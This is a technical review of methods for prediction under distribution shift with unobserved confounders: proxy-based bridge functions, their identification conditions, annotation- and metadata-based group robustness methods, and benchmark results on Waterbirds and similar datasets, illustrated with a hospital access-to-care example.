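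With several source domains, let g(u) be the difference between E[Y|x,u] and the average of h at that u. Fitting the bridge to the sources ensures only that g averages to zero in each of them. Completeness is the assumption that only g = 0 does this, and under it the bridge transfers to any mixture of the same values of U. If U and W are categorical, Tsai and colleagues require at least as many source domains as U has values, at least as many values of W as of U, and full rank in the corresponding matrices. For example, two hospitals and a yes-or-no proxy can be enough for two levels of access, but not for three.

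If U is continuous, no finite number of domains is enough in general. In a counterexample by Tsai and colleagues, U is an angle with density (1 + cos(ru))/2π in domain r. Suppose that after fitting k source domains, the remaining difference is g(u) = cos((k+1)u). It averages to zero in all k of them, so the fit looks perfect, but in domain k+1 it averages to 1/2, and the prediction is wrong by that amount. A difference that oscillates this rapidly may be implausible for something like access to care. Tsai and colleagues expect the error to shrink with more domains if g is smooth, but they leave the rate to future work.

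One source domain can be enough if the analyst also records a concept C, a variable through which the inputs are related to the outcome. For an X-ray image, C could be the radiologist's description. The image can then play the role that the domain played above, provided it carries no further information about the outcome given C and U. This version requires data on C, W and X in the target domain.

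To estimate h for continuous variables, Tsai and colleagues use two regressions. The first predicts W (in practice, many nonlinear functions of W) from x in each domain, and the second regresses Y on those predictions. For the target domain, they rerun only the first regression.

Each of the three simulated tasks has a binary U and three source domains. The measure is the AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

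| Task | Pooled source data | Best other method | Bridge | Trained on target outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.803 | 0.806 | 0.885 | 0.943 |
| 2 | 0.894 | 0.916 | 0.932 | 0.943 |
| 3 | 0.848 | 0.848 | 0.857 | 0.888 |

A small test on real chest X-rays was less successful. Tsai and colleagues resampled the images to change the relation between a patient's sex and a normal result, and used the patient's age as the proxy. With radiology reports as concepts, adaptation recovered much of the lost accuracy. With two source domains and no concepts, it did no better than similar models that used only the source data. They suspect that the domains were too few or too similar. The two sources had P(U=1) = 0.1 and 0.2, so the bridge had to extrapolate from a small difference. Age may also be a poor proxy, since it need not be related to how results are paired with sex.

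### Recovering the confounder instead

The earlier method by Alabdulmohsin and colleagues does estimate the distributions that involve U, which lets it use less target data. It needs a concept and a proxy in the source but only X in the target. For categorical data, it takes the joint distribution of X and W among cases with a given concept and compares it to the same distribution for one particular outcome. An eigendecomposition of the two distributions, written as matrices, gives P(W|U), up to the labelling of the categories. Linear equations then give the remaining terms of the reweighting formula. U must be categorical, with no more values than X or W, and each value must have its own effect on the outcome for a given concept.

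In a simulation, the share of cases with U = 1 rose from 10% in the source to 90% in the target, and the proxy was very noisy. A model trained on the source had an AUROC of 0.686 in the target. A label-shift correction left it at 0.685, and a covariate-shift correction lowered it to 0.327. A neural network that followed the assumed causal structure reached 0.813, compared with 0.917 for reweighting with the true U. Without that structure, the same kind of network reached only 0.673. The direct eigendecomposition for continuous data did worse than no adaptation at this noise level, though it helped when the proxy was less noisy.

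Prashant, Khatami and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Out-of-Distribution Robustness in the Presence of Unobserved Confounders*, also do without the concept. They train a network to predict W from X through a small set of categories, which serve as the values of U. They then combine separate predictors for each category in a mixture and use the target's inputs to set its new weights, so they don't need a proxy in the target.

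As the three models in the table above show, a proxy alone doesn't determine U. Prashant and colleagues therefore assume weak overlap, which means that for each value of U, there is some x at which that value has probability at least η, where η is above one half. If η is close to 1, for example, some patients' records must make it nearly certain that their access is poor. The error in P(U|x) is then at most of order (1 − η)/(2η − 1). This is 0 for η = 1 and 0.125 for η = 0.9, but it is 2 for η = 0.6, which barely constrains a probability. The bridge doesn't need this assumption, because using it doesn't require choosing among models of U that give the same prediction.

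In a simulation with three values of U, this method classified 89.6% of the target cases correctly, compared with 52.3% for the best competitor. The gains on US census data were smaller. One task was to predict employment, with disability as the hidden confounder and public insurance and independent living as its proxies. When the share of disabled people rose from 5% to 95%, the method's accuracy was 70.9%. Ordinary training reached 67.0%, and a method that penalizes differences in error between groups, and had access to disability status, reached 70.2%.

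The comparison with Tsai and colleagues' bridge is uninformative. The bridge needs both a proxy and several domains, but each task supplied only one of the two, and the researchers used random noise for the other. The bridge can't work when its proxy or domain label is pure noise.

### Values of U that the proxy can't tell apart

Completeness often fails because a proxy is too coarse. Rahiminasab, Soumi and colleagues (2026), in *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies*, try to replace completeness with a weaker condition. They put two values of U in the same latent equivalence class if the proxy W has the same distribution under both. The distribution of W in each domain is then a mixture over classes, with weights P(class|x) that depend on the domain. Their rank condition requires the matrix of these weights, with one row for each source domain,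 to have rank equal to the number of classes. If the values of U form only two classes, two sufficiently different hospitals would be enough, however many values U has.

The theorem states that the target's mean outcome is then identifiable, but it fails if values of U in one class affect Y differently. Suppose patients at marker level x are of three kinds:

- patients with good access, whose mean severity is 0
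- patients who live nearby but can't afford care, whose mean severity is 2
- patients in remote areas, whose mean severity is 4

The probability of living far from a clinic is 0.2 for the first two kinds of patient and 0.8 for the third, so the first two form one class. At the first source hospital, each kind makes up a third of the patients. At the second, 5/6 of the patients are of the third kind, and the rest are split evenly between the other two. As in the earlier example, 40% of patients at the first hospital live far from a clinic and mean severity is 2.0, while at the second the figures are 70% and 3.5. The bridge is therefore again (0, 5).

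If 2/3 of the target's patients are remote, 60% live far away and the prediction is 3.0. But the true mean is 2.67 if all the other patients have good access, and 3.33 if none of them can afford care. The target's inputs and proxies are the same in both cases.

The rank condition and the theorem's other assumptions hold in this example. One of them, compatibility, requires that some set of class averages reproduces the mean outcomes in the source domains. With as many source domains as classes, that is always possible. Rahiminasab and colleagues warn that no valid bridge exists if the relevant differences lie within a class, but in this example a bridge fits the sources perfectly and is wrong only in the target. Their proof shows that all bridges that fit the sources make the same prediction in the target, but not that this prediction is correct.

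The conclusion does hold if all values in a class have the same effect on Y at each x, or if their proportions within the class, given x, are the same in every domain. In either case, one can treat the class as a single value of U, and the ordinary conditions apply to this coarser U. So the new condition is weaker than completeness for the original U, but it doesn't protect against shifts that the proxy doesn't detect. An extra source domain can reveal the problem. In the example, a third source where half the patients live far away should have a mean severity of 2.5, and a mean clearly different from that would show that the proportions within a class had changed.

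Rahiminasab and colleagues also propose a method for collecting proxies when each one is expensive, such as an expert's assessment. At each step, the method selects the case for which its estimate of the proxy's distribution is most uncertain. This tends to favour domains unlike those already covered. But it can't make the source domains themselves more diverse. With two source hospitals, the matrix has rank at most 2, however many proxies are collected.

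The main experiments used two source domains, 35 initial cases from each, and 60 queries. Two of every five queries also returned the outcome, giving 24 labelled cases. The confounder, proxy and outcome were simulated in all five datasets, though two datasets used real inputs. The next table gives the mean squared errors at the largest shift.

| Inputs | Ordinary training with a few target outcomes | Bridge without target outcomes | Active method | All target outcomes |
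|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, continuous proxy | 0.728 | 1.093 | 0.402 | 0.197 |
| Simulated, discrete proxy | 0.279 | 0.411 | 0.222 | 0.110 |
| Images of shapes | 1.256 | 1.071 | 0.946 | 0.449 |
| Premature infants | 0.086 | 0.110 | 0.067 | 0.066 |
| US census | 0.158 | 0.150 | 0.132 | 0.128 |

The active method had the lowest error of the three realistic options at this shift, although a simpler method was better on three of the five datasets at the smallest shift.

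In the first row, the outcome is (2U − 1)·X, and X is independent of U. The mean of U rises from about 0.34 in the sources to 0.8 in the target, so the best slope changes from about −0.3 to 0.6. The lowest achievable error is about 0.18. Predicting zero for everyone would give an error of 0.54, and keeping the source slope would give about 1.0. So the bridge without target outcomes did not adapt, and ordinary training with 24 outcomes did worse than predicting zero. The active method made up a good part of the difference.

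These results don't support the theorem, because the experiments don't meet its conditions. The discrete proxy distinguishes four classes, but there are only two source domains. The continuous proxy is a sine of U plus noise, and it has the same distribution at U = 1/16, 5/16, 9/16 and 13/16, although the slope of Y on X ranges from −0.875 to 0.625 across those values. Much of the success probably comes from the 24 outcomes from the target, which the method uses to correct the bridge.

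### Transferring a causal effect

A bridge can also answer what would happen if everyone in the target received a certain treatment x. Iglesias-Alonso, Schur and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies*, prove that for this question the target needs to supply only the proxy. With categorical variables, and E for the source domain, their formula is

q(y|do(x)) = P(y|E,x)·P(W|E,x)†·Q(W)

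The dagger stands for a pseudo-inverse, and Q(W) is the distribution of the proxy in the whole target population. The product of the first two factors is a bridge function for the probability of outcome y.

Estimating the mean outcome under a treatment differs from prediction only in the population one averages over. In the example with h = (0, 5), suppose x is a treatment, and 60% of the target patients who already receive it live far away, but only 50% of all patients do. The predicted mean for those who receive it is still 3.0. If everyone received it, the mean would be 2.5, because patients overall have better access on average than those who now receive it.

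The matrix P(W|E,x) must have rank at least equal to the number of values of U. Iglesias-Alonso and colleagues suggest treating a high condition number, the ratio of the matrix's largest to smallest singular value, as a warning sign. In their simulations with two source domains and 20,000 observations, the errors of both their estimators grew with this number. It is 3.4 for the hospitals with 40% and 70% living far away, and about 20 for those with 40% and 45%. A low value doesn't prove that the proxy is adequate, because the number of values of U is unknown.

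The method was tested on hotel searches by estimating how often users would click on a hotel listed first, with price as the proxy for the hotel's unrecorded features. The website had also ranked hotels at random for some searches, which gave a nearly unbiased answer for comparison. With 25 source hotels and 18 target hotels, the method's average error was 0.044, compared with 0.051 for the plain click rate among the source hotels and 0.053 when price was treated as the confounder itself. The gain is modest. The method also assumes that price does not directly influence the ranking, which is doubtful because the website's ranking algorithm is not public and may well use price.

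### Using the proxy as an ordinary input

If the proxy is available for every patient at deployment, the analyst could add it to the inputs. Its relation to the outcome is neither causal nor stable, but such inputs can still be useful. Reddy and colleagues attribute this usefulness to hidden confounding. They also prove that a predictor must learn relationships specific to each environment to be as informative as possible about the outcome, so a method that keeps only invariant relationships loses information.

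Their simulation illustrates this. A pooled regression reversed the trend between X and Y, and so did several methods designed for invariance. Adding summaries of each environment's inputs, such as the mean and quantiles of X, restored the correct trend. An extra input related to the confounder improved the predictions further, and a regression on the confounder itself did best.

The hospital example shows when this simple approach is better than a bridge. Here we use the last model in the table of possible confounders, where mean severity is 1 or 4, and pool two source hospitals of equal size. The errors below exclude the variation in severity that remains when U is known.

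| Predictor | Error if 2/3 of target patients have poor access | Error if all do |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled regression without distance | 2.06 | 1.56 |
| Bridge | 2.00 | 0 |
| Pooled regression with distance as an input | 1.36 | 1.15 |
| Best possible predictor with distance | 1.33 | 0 |

Under the moderate shift, the bridge corrects the average but gives every patient with marker level x the same prediction. The pooled regression with distance gets the average slightly wrong, but it distinguishes patients who probably have good access from those who probably don't, which matters more. Under the extreme shift, the bridge is far better because the regression still treats patients who live near a clinic as likely to have good access.

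A hospital with two proxies can combine the approaches by using the access questionnaire as an input and distance in the bridge. The proxies must be independent given U, and the source hospitals must still differ enough among patients with the same marker level and questionnaire answers.

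## Annotations and inferred groups as proxies in training neural networks

Neural networks for images and text usually learn from large collections in which nobody recorded variables such as access to care. Developers therefore rely on proxies for the shift variable: people's guesses about it, metadata such as the place and date of a photograph, imperfect group labels, or groups inferred from a first model's mistakes. But most methods that use these proxies reweight the training cases instead of penalizing a linear residual, so the guarantees of anchor regression don't apply to them.

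### Asking people for the missing variable

*Robustness to Spurious Correlations via Human Annotations* (Srivastava, Hashimoto and Liang, 2020) describes an early use of human annotations as proxies for unobserved variables. For example, obesity generally predicts heart disease, but a drug rehabilitation centre may have many thin smokers with heart disease. If the records omit smoking, a model trained on the general population will do badly there. Srivastava et al. show annotators each training case, including its outcome, and ask for a further reason why the inputs led to that outcome. For a thin patient with heart disease, an annotator might suggest smoking.

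The finished model uses only the inputs X, so nobody has to annotate cases at deployment. In training, a random draw from the correct distribution of the missing variable U given X and the outcome Y can replace the patient's true value, because both have the same joint distribution with X and Y. This would also work for anchor regression, whose objective depends only on the joint distribution of X, Y and the anchor A. The annotators contribute knowledge of how U is distributed given X and Y, which the records don't contain. They have to see the outcome, because a guess from X alone adds no information beyond X. In a simulation of patients who sometimes lie about their symptoms, guesses made without the outcome didn't make the model more robust.

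Srivastava and colleagues assume that the distribution of Y given X and U stays the same at deployment. They minimize the worst average loss over all subpopulations that make up at least a share α of the training population. Membership in a subpopulation may depend on X and U but not directly on Y, because otherwise the worst subpopulation would consist of the cases the model gets wrong. To estimate this objective from a finite sample, they convert the written annotations into vectors and assume that cases with similar inputs and annotations have similar expected losses.

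Annotation errors make the result worse by a limited amount. Let D be the average distance between the distribution of the annotation and that of the true U, given X and Y. If both are on the same scale, training on the annotations leaves the robust objective at most

2·L·M·D/α

above its lowest achievable value. M is the largest possible loss, and L limits how fast the expected loss can change with X and U. With the same annotation noise, protecting subpopulations half as large doubles the possible harm. If the annotations have a different form from U, such as sentences that describe an angle, the bound contains a further term for how much the translation distorts distances. For a single noisy proxy in anchor regression, the theory states exactly which shifts remain covered. This bound is less informative, and an analyst usually doesn't know D.

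The experiments used linear and logistic regression, not neural networks. In one, Srivastava and colleagues trained a digit classifier on 4,000 images, about 10% of them upside down and another 10% partly covered, and tested it only on upside-down images. Annotations raised accuracy from 43% to 48%, while giving the method the true transformations raised it to 52%. Shuffling the annotations among the images lowered accuracy to 42%, so the gain came from the annotations' content.

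The second task was to predict whether a police stop in New York led to an arrest. Only 20% of the training stops were in Brooklyn and most of the rest were in Manhattan, but all the test stops were in Brooklyn. Annotations raised accuracy from 60.5% to 62%, nearly half the gain from knowing the true locations. It is less clear why they helped. Adding the annotators' words to the inputs raised accuracy in predicting a stop's location from 61.3% to 64.8%, but adding the arrest outcome instead raised it to 65.9%. The annotators had seen the outcome, so their words may have helped predict location partly because they reflected the outcome.

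### Reweighting covers only situations already seen

A subpopulation is a reweighting of the training data, so it cannot contain a value of U that never occurred there. Suppose access to care is either 1 or −1 for every training patient. Even in the most extreme subpopulations, where everyone has the same access, the mean square of access is still 1. Anchor regression with λ = 5 also covers a town where everyone's access is 2.4. This extrapolation relies on the assumption that the effect of access is linear.

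If access is Gaussian with variance 1, the 10% of patients with the most extreme access, high or low, have a mean squared access of about 4.4. A mean square of 6, the limit of anchor regression with λ = 5, requires a subpopulation of about 4% of patients, which leaves few cases to learn from.

Reweighting has the advantage of not requiring a linear model. It also covers subpopulations selected on X and U together, such as a clinic that admits only patients with both a high marker and poor access. Anchor regression's guarantee excludes this clinic because access there depends on the noise in the marker.

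Group DRO, which minimizes the largest loss of any recorded group, is the usual baseline for neural networks. It protects against every mixture of the recorded groups but gives no guarantee for a new kind of group. The usual measure is worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any group.

### Why inputs and outcomes don't reveal the groups

A feature, such as the background in a photograph of a bird, is spurious if its relation to the outcome changes between environments. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) prove in *ZIN* that an analyst who lacks environment labels cannot detect such features from inputs and outcomes without further assumptions or information.

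The example has a binary outcome Y and two binary inputs, the shape and colour of a digit. The training data mix two environments of equal size. The table shows how often each input agrees with Y under two possible models of how the data arose. In the new environment, the spurious input agrees with Y in only 10% of cases.

| | Model 1: colour is spurious | Model 2: shape is spurious |
|---|---|---|
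| Shape agrees with Y in environments 1 and 2 | 75%, 75% | 80%, 70% |
| Colour agrees with Y in environments 1 and 2 | 80%, 90% | 85%, 85% |
| Shape and colour agree with Y in the pooled data | 75%, 85% | 75%, 85% |
| Accuracy of predicting from shape in a new environment | 75% | 10% |
| Accuracy of predicting from colour in a new environment | 10% | 85% |

The two models produce identical pooled data, including the share of cases in which both inputs agree with Y (63.75%). Any procedure that forms groups from X and Y alone therefore produces the same groups and the same predictor under both models, and that predictor can't be right for both. Recorded environment labels would distinguish the models, because only the spurious input's agreement with Y differs between the environments. This is another case of observational equivalence, like the models with different proxy reliabilities. The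 general theorem is that whenever the data contain a spurious feature related to Y, another model with different stable features produces the same distribution.

Lin and colleagues confirmed this with neural networks on images of handwritten digits, using one dataset for each model. EIIL (environment inference for invariant learning) infers environments using a first model trained in the ordinary way. It reached 67.2% test accuracy when colour was spurious but only 17.8% when shape was. Invariant risk minimization, which looks for features that support the same classifier in every environment, was given the true environment labels. It reached 66.4% when colour was spurious and 84.7% when shape was. So when EIIL succeeds, it is because its built-in assumption about which feature is spurious happens to be right.

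### What metadata must satisfy

ZIN replaces the missing labels with an auxiliary variable, such as the time or place at which someone collected each case. It searches for the division of this variable into environments that makes the current features look least stable, and trains the predictor to withstand that division. Lin and colleagues prove that the method finds the stable features under two main conditions:

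- Once the stable features are known, no division based on the auxiliary variable gives further information about Y.
- For every spurious feature, some division based on the auxiliary variable changes the feature's relation to Y.

Under mild further assumptions, both conditions are also necessary. If the first fails, the method discards stable features, and if the second fails, it keeps spurious ones. The proofs cover selecting features from a list and linear combinations of features, but not a neural network that learns its own features from images.

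Groups built from a model's errors generally violate the first condition. In a yes-or-no task, every case in the error group has the opposite outcome to the model's prediction, so membership and the prediction together determine Y. Access to care also violates the condition, because it directly affects the severity of the disease. Anchor regression allows such an effect, so metadata that suit it may not suit a method that requires the condition.

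The choice of metadata affects accuracy on real data. Lin and colleagues trained networks to classify land cover from satellite data outside Africa and tested them in Africa. Ordinary training reached 58.3% accuracy. ZIN reached 66.1% with latitude and longitude as the auxiliary variable, but only 62.5% with climate records, which themselves help predict land cover. EIIL reached 64.8% without any metadata, so its assumption apparently suited this task.

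In another experiment, the network had to recognize smiling faces in photographs where smiling was spuriously correlated with gender. Worst-case test accuracy rose from 47.6% with ordinary training to 63.5% with four annotated attributes, such as age and hair colour, and to 67.3% with seven. Invariant risk minimization with recorded gender reached 75.0%. High cheekbones, one of the candidate attributes, may well be an effect of smiling, which would violate the first condition.

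*Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026) shows that even when environments are recorded, stable features can't be recovered if the environments aren't diverse enough. It also gives a rank condition under which every spurious component shows up in some difference between environments. Recorded labels in linear models have the same limitation.

### Wrong group labels

Even when training data include group labels, some may be wrong. Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, analyse two common remedies for small groups: discarding data from the large groups until all groups are the same size, and giving cases from small groups more weight. They consider two classes and two backgrounds, with a share p of the background labels flipped at random. They prove that, with unlimited data, both remedies have the same worst-group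 accuracy, which falls smoothly to that of ordinary training as p approaches 50%.

This happens because flipped labels fill the small groups with cases from the large ones. The next table applies the paper's formulas to two minority groups that each make up 2% of the data.

| Wrong background labels | Share of cases labelled as minority that really are | True share of each minority group after rebalancing |
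|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 25% |
| 5% | 44% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 27% | 6.9% |
| 20% | 14% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 4% | 2% |

When minority groups are rare, 5% wrong labels can cause rebalancing to give them less than half of their intended weight. If each minority group made up 20% of the data, the same error rate would lower its share only from 25% to 24%. Label noise is therefore most harmful when minority groups are rare, which is also when ordinary training tends to neglect them.

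The theorem applies to a linear classifier trained with squared loss on fixed features, and it assumes that the groups have the same covariance and means arranged in a particular way. Experiments on larger public datasets showed the same general trend, but nobody has proved the result for a whole network.

Stromberg and colleagues also propose a method that needs no background labels in training. They fit a heavily regularized linear classifier, treat the cases it misclassifies as the minority group, and retrain the last layer of the network with more weight on those cases. On several datasets, this did better than label-based methods once 5% of the labels were wrong. But they still assume that a small set of cases with clean group labels is available for tuning.

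An analyst can account for errors in the labels if the error rate is known. *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups* (2025), which studies how to check a model's fairness when group membership is missing, assumes that whoever supplies the proxy groups also reports how often those proxies are wrong. This rate has to come from outside the main records, as does the reliability of distance as a proxy for access.

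### Groups inferred from a model's own behaviour

Many methods infer groups from the examples on which a first model performs poorly. The standard test is Waterbirds, a collection of bird pictures pasted onto photographs of land or water. In training, 95% of the waterbirds appear on water and 95% of the landbirds on land. A network that relies on the background therefore gets most of the common combinations right and most of the rare ones wrong.

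Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification*, split each class into the cases a network classified correctly and those it misclassified, then train the network to recognize these subclasses separately. On Waterbirds, the misclassified subclasses contained 82% of the landbirds on water and 74% of the waterbirds on land. Worst-group accuracy was 88.0%, compared with 63.3% for ordinary training. For recognizing blond hair in celebrity photographs, it was 86.1%, compared with 40.3%.

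A theorem gives the share of errors that are true minority cases, assuming the first network nearly always follows the spurious feature. If it does so in 98% of cases, the formula gives a share of 72% on Waterbirds, but at 90% it gives only 32%. Garg and colleagues acknowledge that the method fails when the minority cases are easy to learn. Mislabelled pictures are also a problem, because the method treats a landbird on land as a minority case if it is labelled "waterbird". *Optimal Transport Reweighting for Robust Learning under Spurious Correlations and Label Noise* (2026) notes that Waterbirds contains mislabelled pictures.

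Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, instead blurs every training picture and flags those for which a fully trained network changes its prediction. The prediction changed for about 70% of the minority pictures, but for only 7% of the landbirds on land and 4% of the waterbirds on water. Because the majority is so large, only 169 of the 462 flagged pictures were from the minority. Giving the flagged pictures more weight still raised worst-group accuracy from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% for true labels, so the unnecessary weight on some majority pictures evidently did little harm. The result comes from a single training run on one dataset.

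*Debiased Prompt Tuning in Vision-Language Model without Annotations* (2025) infers each image's spurious attribute using a model trained on both images and text, rather than from a model's mistakes. This is closer to human annotation, except that a model assigns the labels. The model's errors would affect reweighting in the same way as other wrong labels.

### Group information in model selection

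Methods that train without group labels often use them at another stage. One well-known method, "just train twice", gives extra weight to examples misclassified by a network whose training stopped early. Kumar points out that developers usually choose the stopping point using a validation set with group labels. The next table lists worst-group accuracies on Waterbirds. It includes the method from *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025), which uses group labels to discourage a network from relying on differences between backgrounds.

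| Method | Group information used | Ordinary training | With the method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Labels in training | 69.1% | 91.2% |
| Group DRO, as reported by Garg and colleagues | Labels in training and validation | 63.3% | 90.7% |
| Just train twice, as reported by Garg and colleagues | Labels in validation | 63.3% | 86.7% |
| Garg and colleagues | Validation set with balanced backgrounds but no labels | 63.3% | 88.0% |
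| Kumar, true groups | Labels in training | 57.3% | 85.8% |
| Kumar, inferred groups | None | 57.3% | 80.8% |

Garg and colleagues choose their settings without group labels, but in the Waterbirds validation set each kind of bird appears about equally often on land and on water. Building such a set requires knowing the backgrounds, so a hospital that never recorded access to care couldn't build one balanced by access.

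Small differences between the methods mean little, because the same method scores very differently from paper to paper. For example, group DRO has a worst-group accuracy of 90.7% in Garg and colleagues' comparison and 78.6% in Park and colleagues', a gap larger than most of the differences between methods in the table.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested several methods under conditions closer to those of a hospital with little data. Most of their datasets were small, and the minority groups made up as little as 1% of the images. They inferred groups by clustering maps of the image regions that the network relied on, but couldn't obtain usable groups for four of the nine dataset versions. In face photographs where a watermark was the spurious feature, only 20% of the images assigned to one minority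 group belonged to it.

Using inferred groups instead of true ones had inconsistent effects on group DRO. In one version of a task to recognize cancer in tissue images, its worst-group accuracy was 75.6% with true groups and 38.6% with inferred ones, below the uncorrected network's 42.1%. On the watermarked faces, it was 4.8% with true groups and 40.8% with inferred ones. More accurate group labels are very unlikely to have caused the lower score on the faces. Delzer and Bender blame model selection, because the validation sets contained only two images from each minority group, so the measured accuracy in such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

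The method with the most consistent gains in the study used no group labels. It generated altered images that changed the network's prediction, then used a teacher to check whether the true class had changed as well. The teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, standing in for a human expert, so this method also depended on outside knowledge about which features matter.

### Generating new environments

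Methods that alter the inputs can go beyond mixtures of situations already seen. *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery* (Matymov, Tran and Filippone, 2025) presents a method that learns which transformations from a family, such as rotations or changes of background, to apply during training. Combined with group DRO, the method reached a worst-group accuracy of 87.8% on Waterbirds, compared with 86.0% for ordinary group DRO in an earlier study. With a smaller network, group DRO scored 78.0% both with and without the method.

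Matymov and colleagues also prove a bound on the expected loss when the mix of transformations at deployment differs from the learned one. The bound grows with the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two mixes, a standard measure of how much distributions differ. The loss is never above 1, and a divergence of 0.5 adds 0.5 to the bound, so the bound is useful only for mixes close to the learned one. They leave open how the bound relates to worst-case performance under other shifts.

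The developer must also specify the family of transformations in advance. This is feasible for backgrounds and rotations because people know how to change them without changing the correct answer. But to generate data for patients with worse access to care, the hospital would need to know how access affects both the blood marker and disease severity, and its records don't contain that information.
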